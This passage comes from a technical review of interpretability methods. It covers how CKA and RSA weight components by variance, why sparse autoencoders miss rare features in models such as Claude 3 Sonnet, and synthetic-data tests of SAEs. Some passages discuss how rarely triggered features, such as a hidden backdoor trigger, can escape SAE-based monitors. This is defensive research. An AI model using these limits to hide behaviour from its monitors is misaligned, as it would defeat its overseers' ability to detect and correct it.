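Here λᵢ is the variance of component i in the first network, and μⱼ is the variance of component j in the second. The term ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² is 1 if the two components follow the same pattern over the inputs and 0 if their patterns are unrelated. Each match counts in proportion to the product of the two components' variances. If the networks share a component with a tenth of the largest component's variance, that match counts a hundredth as much as a match on the largest one. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this on brain recordings. When they replaced one component at a time with noise, the drop in CKA scaled with the square of that component's variance.

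### A direction with 1% of the variance

Suppose a layer has two independent features, A and B, each present in half of the inputs. Their directions are at right angles, and A is about ten times as strong, so A has 99% of the variance and B has 1%. The network produces two yes-or-no outputs for every input. A alone determines the first and B alone determines the second, so B determines half of the outputs.

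*Ablation* measures a feature's importance more directly, by removing the feature and measuring the effect on the output. In this example, removing a feature means setting it to its average strength on every input. The answer that depended on it is then right only half the time, and overall accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. The table compares each altered layer with the intact one. For RSA, the comparison uses Euclidean distances between the four possible kinds of input.

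| | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance that remains | 1% | 99% |
| RSA with the intact layer | −0.50 | 0.99999 |
| CKA with the intact layer | 0.01 | 0.99995 |
| Correct answers | 75% | 75% |

A ranks first by variance, with 99 times as much as B, but the two tie by ablation. If a third question also depended on B, removing B would lower accuracy to 67%, while removing A would lower it only to 83%. B would then rank first by ablation and still last by variance. The RSA and CKA scores would not change, because neither method uses the outputs.

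CKA can also make similar layers look different. Suppose a second network has the same two features, but B has 99% of its variance and A has 1%. The CKA of the two layers is 0.02, although a linear map can rebuild each layer exactly from the other. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can approach zero even when such a map is perfect, and that a CKA close to 1 guarantees that a linear map from one layer can predict the other well, as measured by variance explained. Such a map can still miss a low-variance feature, since the layer without B predicts 99% of the intact layer's variance but nothing about B.

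### Easy and hard features

Trained networks can develop such differences on their own. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks with 32 binary inputs and two outputs. The easy output copied one input, and the hard output was 1 if an odd number of four other inputs were 1. After training, the networks got both outputs right on new inputs.

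The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last layer before the outputs they could predict from each feature's value. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one only about 5%, according to *Representation biases*, a follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025).

A plot of the first two principal components showed two distinct clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard one. When the researchers kept only these two components, the easy output was still perfect, but the hard output was at chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. Training on additional easy features pushed the hard feature into later components.

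Both features controlled their outputs. For each feature, the researchers took the difference between the activations predicted with the feature present and with it absent. By adding or subtracting a multiple of this difference, they could flip the corresponding output on every input without changing the other output. The hard feature needed a smaller change than the easy one.

Learning order explains part of the gap in variance between the easy and hard features. The networks learned the easy feature almost at once, but its variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the hard output was improving fastest. Training the networks on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still had more variance.

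Complexity also matters because a network can build a hard feature from simpler parts in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". Each way leaves different intermediate results in the layer, and a regression on the final value misses much of their variance. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also measured the variance explained by every combination of the inputs behind a hard feature. The gap between the easy and hard features remained large when the networks learned both together. When they learned the hard one first, the gap vanished or, in some cases, slightly reversed. So part of the original gap came from counting only the final value as the hard feature.

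Lampinen and colleagues tested the effect of prevalence by training networks on two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The networks got all four right, but the rarer features explained less variance than equally difficult common ones. They suggest that frequent features are learned earlier because they receive more training updates. But some difference would appear even if the features were equally strong, because variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the feature's frequency. This is 0.25 for a feature present half the time and 0.09 for one present 10% of the time. Even the rarer features in this experiment were far more common than a typical hidden trigger.

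Simpler features did not always have more variance. With the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout (switching off random units during training), the hard feature ended up with slightly more variance than the easy one. When residual networks, a common kind of image network, classified pictures of single objects, the object's shape had the most variance, although the networks learned it most slowly. In transformers, a feature tended to have more variance near the output if the model had to produce its value earlier. Variance thus depended on many details of training that had little to do with what a feature was for.

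### Comparing networks that compute the same thing

These differences affect comparisons between networks. Under RSA, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone, and very different from one trained on the hard feature alone. The easy feature had so much variance that it largely determined the distances.

More surprisingly, Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks on different pairs of features and found that two networks computing the same hard functions could appear less similar to each other than to a network computing only easy ones. Cosine and Euclidean distances gave qualitatively similar results. The hard networks had no easy output whose variance could mask the rest, so the more likely explanation is that each network built its hard features in its own way, spreading their variance over different directions.

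The 2025 paper points out a consequence for neuroscience. Researchers often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's and treat the result as a *noise ceiling*, the best score they can expect from a model. In the experiment with hard functions, a network that computed only easy functions would have beaten this ceiling even though it couldn't do any of the hard tasks, because it resembled the hard networks more than they resembled each other.

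### Tests on low-variance signals

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt had raised the concern about CKA before these experiments, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021). They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with those that had the least variance. They counted a change as detectable if it exceeded the usual distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. CKA did not detect the deletions until 97% of the components were gone. By then, a probe's accuracy at telling positive from negative sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%.

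Cloos and colleagues started with random numbers and adjusted them until they had a CKA close to 1 with neural recordings from monkeys. Depending on the current rule, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. In one of the data sets, a decoder identified the rule less accurately from the artificial data than from the real recordings, even at the highest CKA scores.

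More recent tests found similar results. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) removed only the first principal component, and CKA with the original representation fell to 0.27, so this one direction accounted for most of the score.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, some with an extra penalty that pushed units to specialise in single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5% with the penalty. RSA was 0.958 for ordinary networks and 0.961 for specialised ones, and CKA was 0.976 for both. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks were right 32% of the time and the specialised ones 28%. Networks with nearly identical scores can therefore behave differently on unusual inputs. This is only indirect evidence about low-variance features, because the experiment did not isolate them.

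Different methods can lead to the same conclusion. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) repeated an RSA study of scene perception with CKA. CKA gave higher scores in a later visual region, where a few components dominate, and lower scores in early visual areas, where the signal is spread over many. But the two methods' results correlated at 0.91 across brain regions, and the main finding held under both. This is good evidence that the main finding is robust, though a low-variance signal that both methods miss wouldn't lower their agreement.

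### The case for weighting by variance

Variance is often a reasonable guide to what matters in a representation. Kornblith and colleagues argue that networks trained from different random seeds have similar large components, and that distances dominated by these components are useful in practice, for example to judge whether two images look alike. Large components also shape later learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a layer containing an easy and a hard feature, both highly predictive of the label, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. In 2024, Fel and colleagues found that simpler features tended to matter more to the decisions of image networks trained on natural photographs, although complex features also contributed.

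Comparing representations by variance also has a mathematical defence. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA is the normalised average agreement between two networks' linear readouts of random targets, when the readouts are fitted with a penalty on large weights. A low-variance feature counts for little because reading it out takes large weights. This is sensible for someone who wants to know what a later layer can easily use, but the average gives no extra weight to an important target, such as whether a request is dangerous. For a feature they already know about, researchers can instead compare the readouts for that one target, which Harvey and colleagues suggest may be useful for testing specific hypotheses.

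An alternative to weighting by variance is *whitening*, which rescales every principal component to the same variance. In the two-feature example, A and B would then count equally. Applying CKA to whitened activations gives a score closely related to *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), an older method.

But whitening also amplifies noise. Suppose two networks have features A and B in the same proportions as before, plus 98 directions of faint noise that is unrelated across the networks. Both networks answer every question correctly, and their CKA is almost exactly 1. After whitening, only 2 of the 100 directions match, so the score is 0.02 and the networks look almost unrelated, even though they do the same thing. Whitening would still reveal the loss of B. If noise replaced B in one network, the whitened score would halve, while CKA would hardly change.

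Kornblith and colleagues found something similar in real networks. They trained ten image networks with the same design from different random seeds and looked for each layer's closest match in the other networks. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, while two versions of CCA did so 1.4% and 10.6% of the time. CKA's advantage was much smaller in transformers, the design behind today's language models, where every method had some success and one version of CCA was among the best. Kornblith and colleagues also proved that any score unaffected by such rescaling gives the same result for all layers whose activations on n inputs span n dimensions, which can happen whenever a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs.

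Harvey and colleagues describe a setting that moves gradually from CCA to CKA, so researchers can give low-variance directions more weight without treating all directions equally. The Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations onto the other and measures the remaining difference, is also a compromise between the two. In Ding and colleagues' test on BERT, it detected the deletions after about 85% of the components were gone, when probe accuracy had fallen to 70%. A weighted form of CCA detected them at about 55%, but it also rated the seventh layers of two BERT models with different random seeds as further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of the same model. For the layer without B in the two-feature example, the angular form of the Procrustes score is 0.94, compared with 0.99995 for CKA. The Procrustes score is more sensitive to B, but 0.94 is still far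 too high to show that half of the outputs have become guesses.

### Representation and computation

In the 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond the choice of score, because a system's activations need not resemble its computations. Their extreme example is *homomorphic encryption*, a technique for calculating with encrypted data. Each step produces an encrypted result, which decrypts to the answer the ordinary calculation would give. Such a system uses information that no simple probe or comparison of distances would reveal. The example shows that this is possible, but not that ordinary networks work this way. The technique is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that the need for efficiency may push brains and networks towards more readable representations.

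The paper also considers whether "bias" is the right word, since differences in variance reflect real differences in how a network computes its features and have real effects. It argues that researchers can still draw biased conclusions from these differences, because they may study the features that produce strong signals and overlook others. The paper does not reject the methods, because the features they find can be real and important.

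Lampinen and colleagues recommend using several scores, but they doubt that this will be enough, because different scores often lead to the same conclusions. Ignoring variance altogether would create a new bias, because some dimensions are noise that doesn't affect behaviour. In their small network with two outputs, at most two dimensions of the last layer can affect the answers. Ablation and similar experiments give stronger evidence, but researchers usually choose what to ablate using PCA, regression or clustering, so they don't test features that these tools miss. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contributions of others, making that feature seem like the only cause.

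Their main proposal is to start from behaviour. Researchers would describe what a system does as fully as possible, across many varied situations, and check which representations account for each behaviour. In the network with an easy and a hard output, they would soon notice that the large components did not explain the hard output and could search for whatever did. This is much more difficult for a system with a vast range of inputs and outputs. If a behaviour appears only after a rare trigger, the researchers may never see it, and so would have no reason to look for the feature behind it.

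## Which concepts got a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

An SAE can give a feature its own latent however little variance the feature has. But a dictionary has a limited number of latents, and training determines which features get them. The first large study of this question used Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Two months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, reported which concepts had latents of their own in three SAEs of different sizes. Far stronger models have since replaced Claude 3 Sonnet, but later work on rare features still builds on this study. (The paper calls latents "features", so a concept that "has a feature" in its terms has a latent.)

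### Three dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs on activations from the model's middle layer. In each SAE, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. They counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents | Dead | Alive | One divided by the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
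| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

The largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many alive ones.

Some of the extra latents in the larger SAEs captured finer distinctions. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Other extra latents represented concepts that the smallest SAE seemed to lack. For example, the two larger SAEs had a group of latents for earthquakes, but the researchers found nothing related among the nearest latents in the smallest SAE.

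### Matching a concept to a latent

To find out whether a concept had a latent, the researchers gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each latent based on text where it fired. A human rater judged whether any explanation named the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responded to. "Mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" barely counted, while "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not.

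Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many of them. In the largest SAE, however, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They therefore concluded that the model contained many more features than the SAE had captured.

The 60% figure is rough. The search would have missed a borough's latent if the latent ranked below fifth on the last token or if its explanation was too vague. It could also have counted a latent for only one aspect of a borough as a match.

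### The frequency threshold

The researchers then looked at what the missing concepts had in common. They chose four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) with 100 to 200 concepts in each. They included both common and rare concepts, and preferred those with one-word names that have few other common meanings. To estimate a concept's frequency, they searched for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. This produced some false matches, such as for the element lead.

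Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, while elements with few or no mentions did not. The other categories followed the same pattern, with roughly the same threshold. In each SAE, a concept became more than 50% likely to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the results for the three SAEs fell on nearly the same S-shaped curve. The curve rises gradually, so some concepts below the threshold have latents.

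For the largest SAE, which has 12 million alive latents, the rule gives a threshold slightly below one mention in 12 million tokens, or about one mention in a hundred novels. The estimate of 12 million may be a little low, because a latent that fires on one token in 12 million has a 43% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million tokens and so being counted as dead.

A phrase that appears once in a billion tokens is about 83 times rarer than this threshold. Templeton and colleagues estimated that an SAE would need on the order of a billion alive latents to have one specific to such a phrase. If 65% of the latents still died, the SAE would need about 2.9 billion in total.

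If a feature must appear a fixed number of times in the training data for an SAE to learn it, the amount of data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data, so it would grow with the square of the number of latents. Going from 12 million to a billion alive latents would therefore take about 83 × 83, or nearly 7,000, times as much compute. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model itself, and that the field needed far more efficient methods.

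The four categories contain things with names, so their frequency is easy to count. Many features that matter for safety have no name. For example, nobody can search a text collection for every passage where a model represents its own answer as false. The threshold may well apply to such features too, but this study couldn't test that.

### Why frequent features come first

A simple model explains why an SAE would learn features in order of frequency. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a decision about where to spend a fixed number of latents. Suppose every feature is either on or off. If a feature has no latent, the SAE incurs a loss of 1 each time the feature occurs. If it has one, the SAE reconstructs it perfectly and incurs only the sparsity penalty λ, which is less than 1. A latent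 for a feature with frequency p therefore reduces the average loss by

p × (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.1, a latent for a feature that occurs once in a thousand tokens lowers the average loss by 0.0009, and a latent for one that occurs once in a billion lowers it by a millionth of that. An SAE with N latents therefore has the lowest loss when they represent the N most frequent features.

This model may also explain the threshold. Templeton and colleagues speculated about a link with Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the nth most frequent item is about 1/n as frequent as the first. If features follow this law, the rarest one to get a latent has a frequency proportional to 1/N, which fits the observed threshold.

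In the model, each feature needs only one latent, but some features have several dimensions. The time of the week, for instance, might form a circle in activation space, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. An SAE can cover a circle with a few latents or with dozens, and each additional latent lowers the loss a little. If the circle is common enough, another latent there can lower the loss more than the first latent for a rare feature. Michaud and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which the most frequent feature could absorb latents indefinitely, and an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

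The researchers don't know whether this happens in real SAEs. When they trained small SAEs on artificial circles and spheres whose points also varied in strength, the loss stopped improving early, leaving latents free for other features. If real features have a similar shape, the problem may be minor.

### Two caveats about the threshold

Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs on text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's own training text, so a concept rare in one was also rare in the other. If a rare concept has no SAE feature, the study cannot show whether the model lacked one too or had one that rarely appeared in the SAE's training data. In response to the once-in-a-billion estimate, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argued that SAEs find the features of whatever data they are given.

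A later experiment supports the commenter. In September 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that even their largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to biological weapons. The most relevant latents concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. After the researchers added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training data, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded to discussions of modifying pathogens, for example to help a virus evade defences. Another important latent concerned the dispersal of viral particles.

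The language model was the same in both cases, so the SAE's training data must have made the difference. The model's own training data may also matter, since a model may not represent a concept that was absent from it. But changing the SAE's data can move the threshold for a chosen topic without a larger dictionary. A feature that is common in use can also be missing from an SAE if the SAE's training data lacks examples of it. For instance, the original SAEs were not trained on any text in the format of Claude's conversations with users. Even so, many of their latents responded sensibly to images, which were also absent from their training data.

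The second caveat is that several broader latents can together identify a concept that has no latent of its own. In Templeton and colleagues' example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would be enough to specify New York City. Many of the missing boroughs may be recoverable this way. However, someone inspecting the latents one at a time would have to know which combination to look for, and a monitor for New York City that used only one of these latents would also flag every other large non-capital city or every other place in the state.

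### Olah's "dark matter"

In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah discussed the missing features in a short essay, "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?". It appeared in the company's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal notes meant to be read like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

Olah compares SAEs to a telescope. The first SAEs showed only the brightest stars, which are the most common and important features, and better SAEs show fainter ones. But most features in a network may be so rare that no SAE will ever resolve them, unless researchers find much more efficient methods. Researchers could then study those features only through their effects, as astronomers study dark matter.

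The essay uses Claude's knowledge of San Francisco to estimate how many features the SAE missed. The largest SAE had latents for some of the city's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah assumes each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places. This suggests at least a hundred times as many features as the roughly 13 million the SAE had resolved, each correspondingly rarer. Claude could also identify Olah, although the SAE was far from having a latent for him. There may also be large numbers of features for memorised passages, each firing only on its own passage.

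The estimate assumes that a model needs a separate feature for every concept it represents. If the model represents a coffee shop by combining more general features, far fewer features could be missing.

### Are rare features less important?

Olah says in passing that these features are "less important, since they're uncommon". This is true if importance means a feature's average effect on the model's predictions, because even a severe error on one token in a billion barely changes the average loss.

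Rare features can matter as a group. Suppose a network has 1.2 billion features whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and an SAE has found the 12 million most frequent. The missing 99% would account for 21% of all the times a feature fires. If frequency fell more steeply, in proportion to 1/rank^1.5, as in Michaud and colleagues' simulation, they would account for only 0.02%. The frequency threshold for getting a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fits Zipf's law better. It fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of alive latents, by a factor of about 11 between the smallest and the largest SAE. The steeper curve would predict a factor of about 38 if every additional latent went to a new feature.

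Harm is different, because a rare event can do as much damage each time as a common one. If a company's models process a trillion tokens a day, a feature that fires once per billion tokens would fire a thousand times a day. If each firing led to a destructive command or a usable recipe for a pathogen, the feature would matter despite its low average.

How often a concept appears in training data is also a poor guide to how often it comes up in use. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will ask for it deliberately and repeatedly, and an attacker who has planted a trigger can use it at will. Biological weapons were too rare a topic in the SAE's training data to receive specific latents, but Anthropic's researchers considered the topic important enough to go back and add them.

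Most rare features are probably unimportant, as Olah suggests, and few people would worry about a missing latent for a coffee shop. But a feature for a pathogen can be just as rare, so we cannot tell from frequency alone which missing features matter.

### Dark matter as unexplained variance

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" differently, to mean the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reproduce. The two kinds overlap because a missing feature leaves some variance unexplained, though very little if the feature is rare. An SAE could also leave a lot of variance unexplained for reasons unrelated to missing features.

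Engels and colleagues found evidence of such reasons in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. For each token, they tried to predict the SAE's error (the difference between the activations and the SAE's reconstruction) from the activations with a linear map. The map predicted about half of the error, with a range of 15% to 72% across SAEs. They called this part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

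In the middle layers of the Gemma models, larger dictionaries reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error about the same when the number of active latents was fixed. Because larger dictionaries learn new features, Engels and colleagues inferred that the missing features belong mostly to the linear error. They also trained new SAEs on each error separately. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest but consistent with the inference.

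Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size. Explained variance is still a poor measure of progress on rare features, because nonlinear error can make the score level off while the dictionary is still gaining new features. A developer who watched only the score might stop too early.

### The recovery principle

Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent serves a single feature. In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg proved a related result without this assumption in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Under their *recovery principle*, larger SAEs recover a larger share of the network's features, starting with the most prevalent.

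The proof depends on several other assumptions. The activations must be an exact sum of features with fixed directions, and these directions must be distinct enough that the sum determines which features are present. Every input must contain the same number of features, K, and the SAE must use at most K latents per input. No feature may always occur together with another, since an SAE could not tell them apart. Feature strengths must vary over a continuous range, with no values too common or too rare. The SAE's loss must be within a constant factor of the best possible.

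Under these conditions, an SAE with m latents recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the feature's frequency, C is a constant, and T(m) is the combined frequency of all features except the m most frequent. A feature is safe if it is common compared with everything the dictionary has no room for.

This guarantee is much weaker than the threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank to the power 1.5, the theorem guarantees a number of features proportional to the cube root of m, which for a million latents is 100 times a constant. Under Zipf's law, it may guarantee none. In the example with 1.2 billion features, the missing features are together 4.6 times as frequent as the most frequent feature, so even that feature meets the condition only if C is below about 0.2. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak and report that SAEs recovered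 far more features in simulations.

Researchers tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 latents on the embeddings of 90 million texts. If the theory is right, features found by a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the latents for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nemotron model had a counterpart with a similar direction in all five larger SAEs. Latents that fired more often were more likely to reappear. When the researchers matched latents by when they fired instead of by direction, the figures were 60% and 66%.

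The theory also predicts that SAEs trained on different texts will share the features that are prevalent in both. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match across pairs of these SAEs. For principal components, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero. This is further evidence that an SAE's training data affects which features it learns, although many common features appear with either set of texts.

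These results are encouraging for common features, since earlier studies had found that SAEs often learn different latents even when only the random seed changes. They are less informative about rare features, because the largest dictionary had about 90 times fewer latents than were alive in Anthropic's largest SAE, and a feature too rare for any of the SAEs to learn cannot affect the persistence figure. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on activations inside a language model, which is what Templeton and colleagues studied.

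### Absorption and rare letters

The theory also predicts how latents for general features, such as a word's first letter, change with SAE size. A small SAE may have one latent for all words that begin with "a". In a medium-sized SAE, this latent may miss some of those words because more specific latents have taken over, but in a large enough SAE it should fire on all of them again. Peng and colleagues found examples of this pattern, and the gaps disappeared when they allowed more active latents in the smaller SAEs.

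*Feature absorption* occurs when more specific latents take over some of a general latent's cases. For example, a latent for words that begin with "s" might fail to fire on "short" because a latent for "short" already includes the first-letter information. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is smaller for one active latent than for two. As a result, even when a feature is frequent enough to have its own latent, that latent can be unreliable.

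In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no sign that absorption affects rare features most. C²R is a training penalty that discourages similar latents from sharing a feature. It reduced the average absorption rate in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B from 19% to 7%. The penalty is weaker for latents that fire less often, so the researchers checked whether rare features were at a disadvantage by comparing the frequency of each of the 26 first letters with its absorption rate.

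Rare letters had no more absorption than common ones. Q, J and X had absorption rates below 10%, similar to or lower than those of C and S. The ordinary correlation between frequency and absorption was +0.30, which was not statistically significant, while the rank correlation was +0.40 and just significant (p = 0.04). Common letters may therefore have slightly more absorption, possibly because absorption requires specific words that are frequent enough to get their own latents, and common letters have more of those words.

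Jin and colleagues made this comparison on an SAE trained without their penalty, so it doesn't show how well the penalty works for rare features. Even the rarest letters are far more common than one token in 12 million. The result is encouraging for moderately rare features that already have a latent, but it cannot be extended to features near or below the threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet.

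## Sparse autoencoders tested on synthetic data

Nobody has a complete list of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet or any other large language model. Researchers can check for features they already have in mind, such as the boroughs of London, but they can't count the ones they haven't thought of. Synthetic activations avoid this problem because researchers choose the feature directions themselves. They also decide how often each feature fires, and add up the active features to produce as many activations as they need. They then train an SAE on these sums and compare its latents with the directions they chose.

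Researchers can use synthetic data to test scores as well as SAEs. On real activations, a high explained variance could mean that the SAE has found the model's features, or that it has reconstructed the activations some other way. On synthetic activations, the true features are known, so researchers can calculate the share that the SAE recovered and check whether higher scores go with more recovered features.

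### Equal scores, unequal recovery

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, each with a random direction. On average, 20 features were active on each input. The firing frequencies were *log-uniform* between 6.3% and about 3 in a million, meaning that every tenfold range of frequencies contained about the same number of features. More than a third of the features fired on fewer than one input in 10,000.

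The experiment compared four SAE designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on every input. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE has smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own. Every SAE had 3,200 latents, one for each feature, and a target of 20 active latents per input, so the settings didn't force it to leave out any features.

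All four SAE designs reached an explained variance of 0.71, so this metric did not distinguish TopK, which recovered 43% of the features, from the other three, which recovered 7 to 9%. A feature counts as recovered if the SAE has a latent pointing in nearly the same direction. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, as the recovery principle in the previous section predicts.

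The score is insensitive to rare features because a feature's variance is nearly proportional to its frequency. The rarest half of these features hold only about 0.7% of the total variance, so an SAE that reconstructed only the other half, but did so perfectly, would score 0.993. If the 57% of features that TopK missed were the rarest ones, they held about 1.5% of the variance, and most of TopK's 0.29 shortfall from a perfect score came from errors on features it had recovered.

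The other three designs show a different problem. SAEs that recovered roughly 8% of the features scored 0.71, even though the most frequent 8% account for only a little over half of the variance. Their latents must have reconstructed part of the activations without matching the underlying features.

### Is the setting too crowded?

With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, the features overlap heavily. When 20 features are active, each with a strength of about 1, they typically add or subtract √(20/100) ≈ 0.45 along the direction of an absent feature. A feature that is present adds about 1, so this interference is nearly half as large as the signal. Real models have far more dimensions. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304, so even with 100 active features at random angles, the interference would be only √(100/2,304) ≈ 0.21.

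In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on 16 synthetic data sets with 768 dimensions. They varied the number of features from 3,072 to 12,288, and the feature frequencies from all equal to inversely proportional to rank. The autoencoders generally did well when there were few features and their frequencies were similar, but much worse as the number of features grew or the frequencies became more uneven.

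Crowding alone could make TopK SAEs fail. When all features were equally frequent, the average cosine similarity between TopK's latents and the true directions was 0.98 with 3,072 features but 0.18 with 12,288. Choi and colleagues note that nobody knows which of these settings is closest to real activations. The 7 to 9% in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment is therefore a poor estimate of the share of features an SAE finds in a language model.

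A second version of the experiment helps separate the effects of crowding and rarity. It had the same number of features and dimensions, but every feature fired on 0.625% of inputs, so an average of 20 were again active at once. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so crowding alone didn't prevent recovery. TopK's drop from 99.9% to 43% came from changing only the frequencies, which is the experiment's clearest evidence that rarity causes features to go missing.

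The other designs don't provide the same evidence that rarity prevents recovery, because they failed even when all 3,200 features were equally frequent. In that test, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK recovered only 3, even fewer than when the frequencies were uneven. These results do show that an autoencoder can explain much of the variance while recovering almost none of the features.

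Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its strict quota leaves less room for alternative ways to rebuild the activations.

### Random baselines on real activations

Because the true features in real activations are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with baselines in which part of the SAE stayed fixed at random values during training. They argued that if a score measures whether an SAE has learned the model's features, the fully trained SAEs should do much better than these baselines.

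There were three kinds of baseline. In the first, the latent directions stayed random, and only the encoder and biases were trained. In the second, the directions were trained but the encoder stayed random, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. In the third, the directions were trained, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives results averaged over three random seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents per token.

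| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing score measures how well a single latent identifies a concept such as a person's profession or a text's language. Random guessing scores 0.5. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a common concept by chance. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

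Explanations of the latents were also nearly as good for the SAE whose directions stayed near their random start as for the trained SAE. When a language model used the explanations to predict which texts activated a latent, it was 88% accurate for the former and 90% accurate for the latter.

The trained SAE still did better on most measures. Across three layers from two models, its explained variance was significantly higher in all 30 comparisons, its probing accuracy in 21 and its causal editing score in 20. No baseline in the table matched it in every column.

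The baselines also learn more than their names suggest. A cosine similarity limit of 0.8 lets a latent turn up to 37 degrees from its starting direction, so one that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with a chosen feature, explained variance fell to 0.69 and the causal editing score to 0.68. Partial alignment with real features may therefore explain some of this baseline's success.

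An even stricter control randomises the language model itself. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) compares SAEs trained on ordinary Pythia models with SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, both had similar interpretability and reconstruction scores. A model with random weights has learned nothing from text, but its activations still depend on its input tokens, so a latent could earn a good score by responding to a single word. This is probably why the paper calls for measures of how abstract a feature is.

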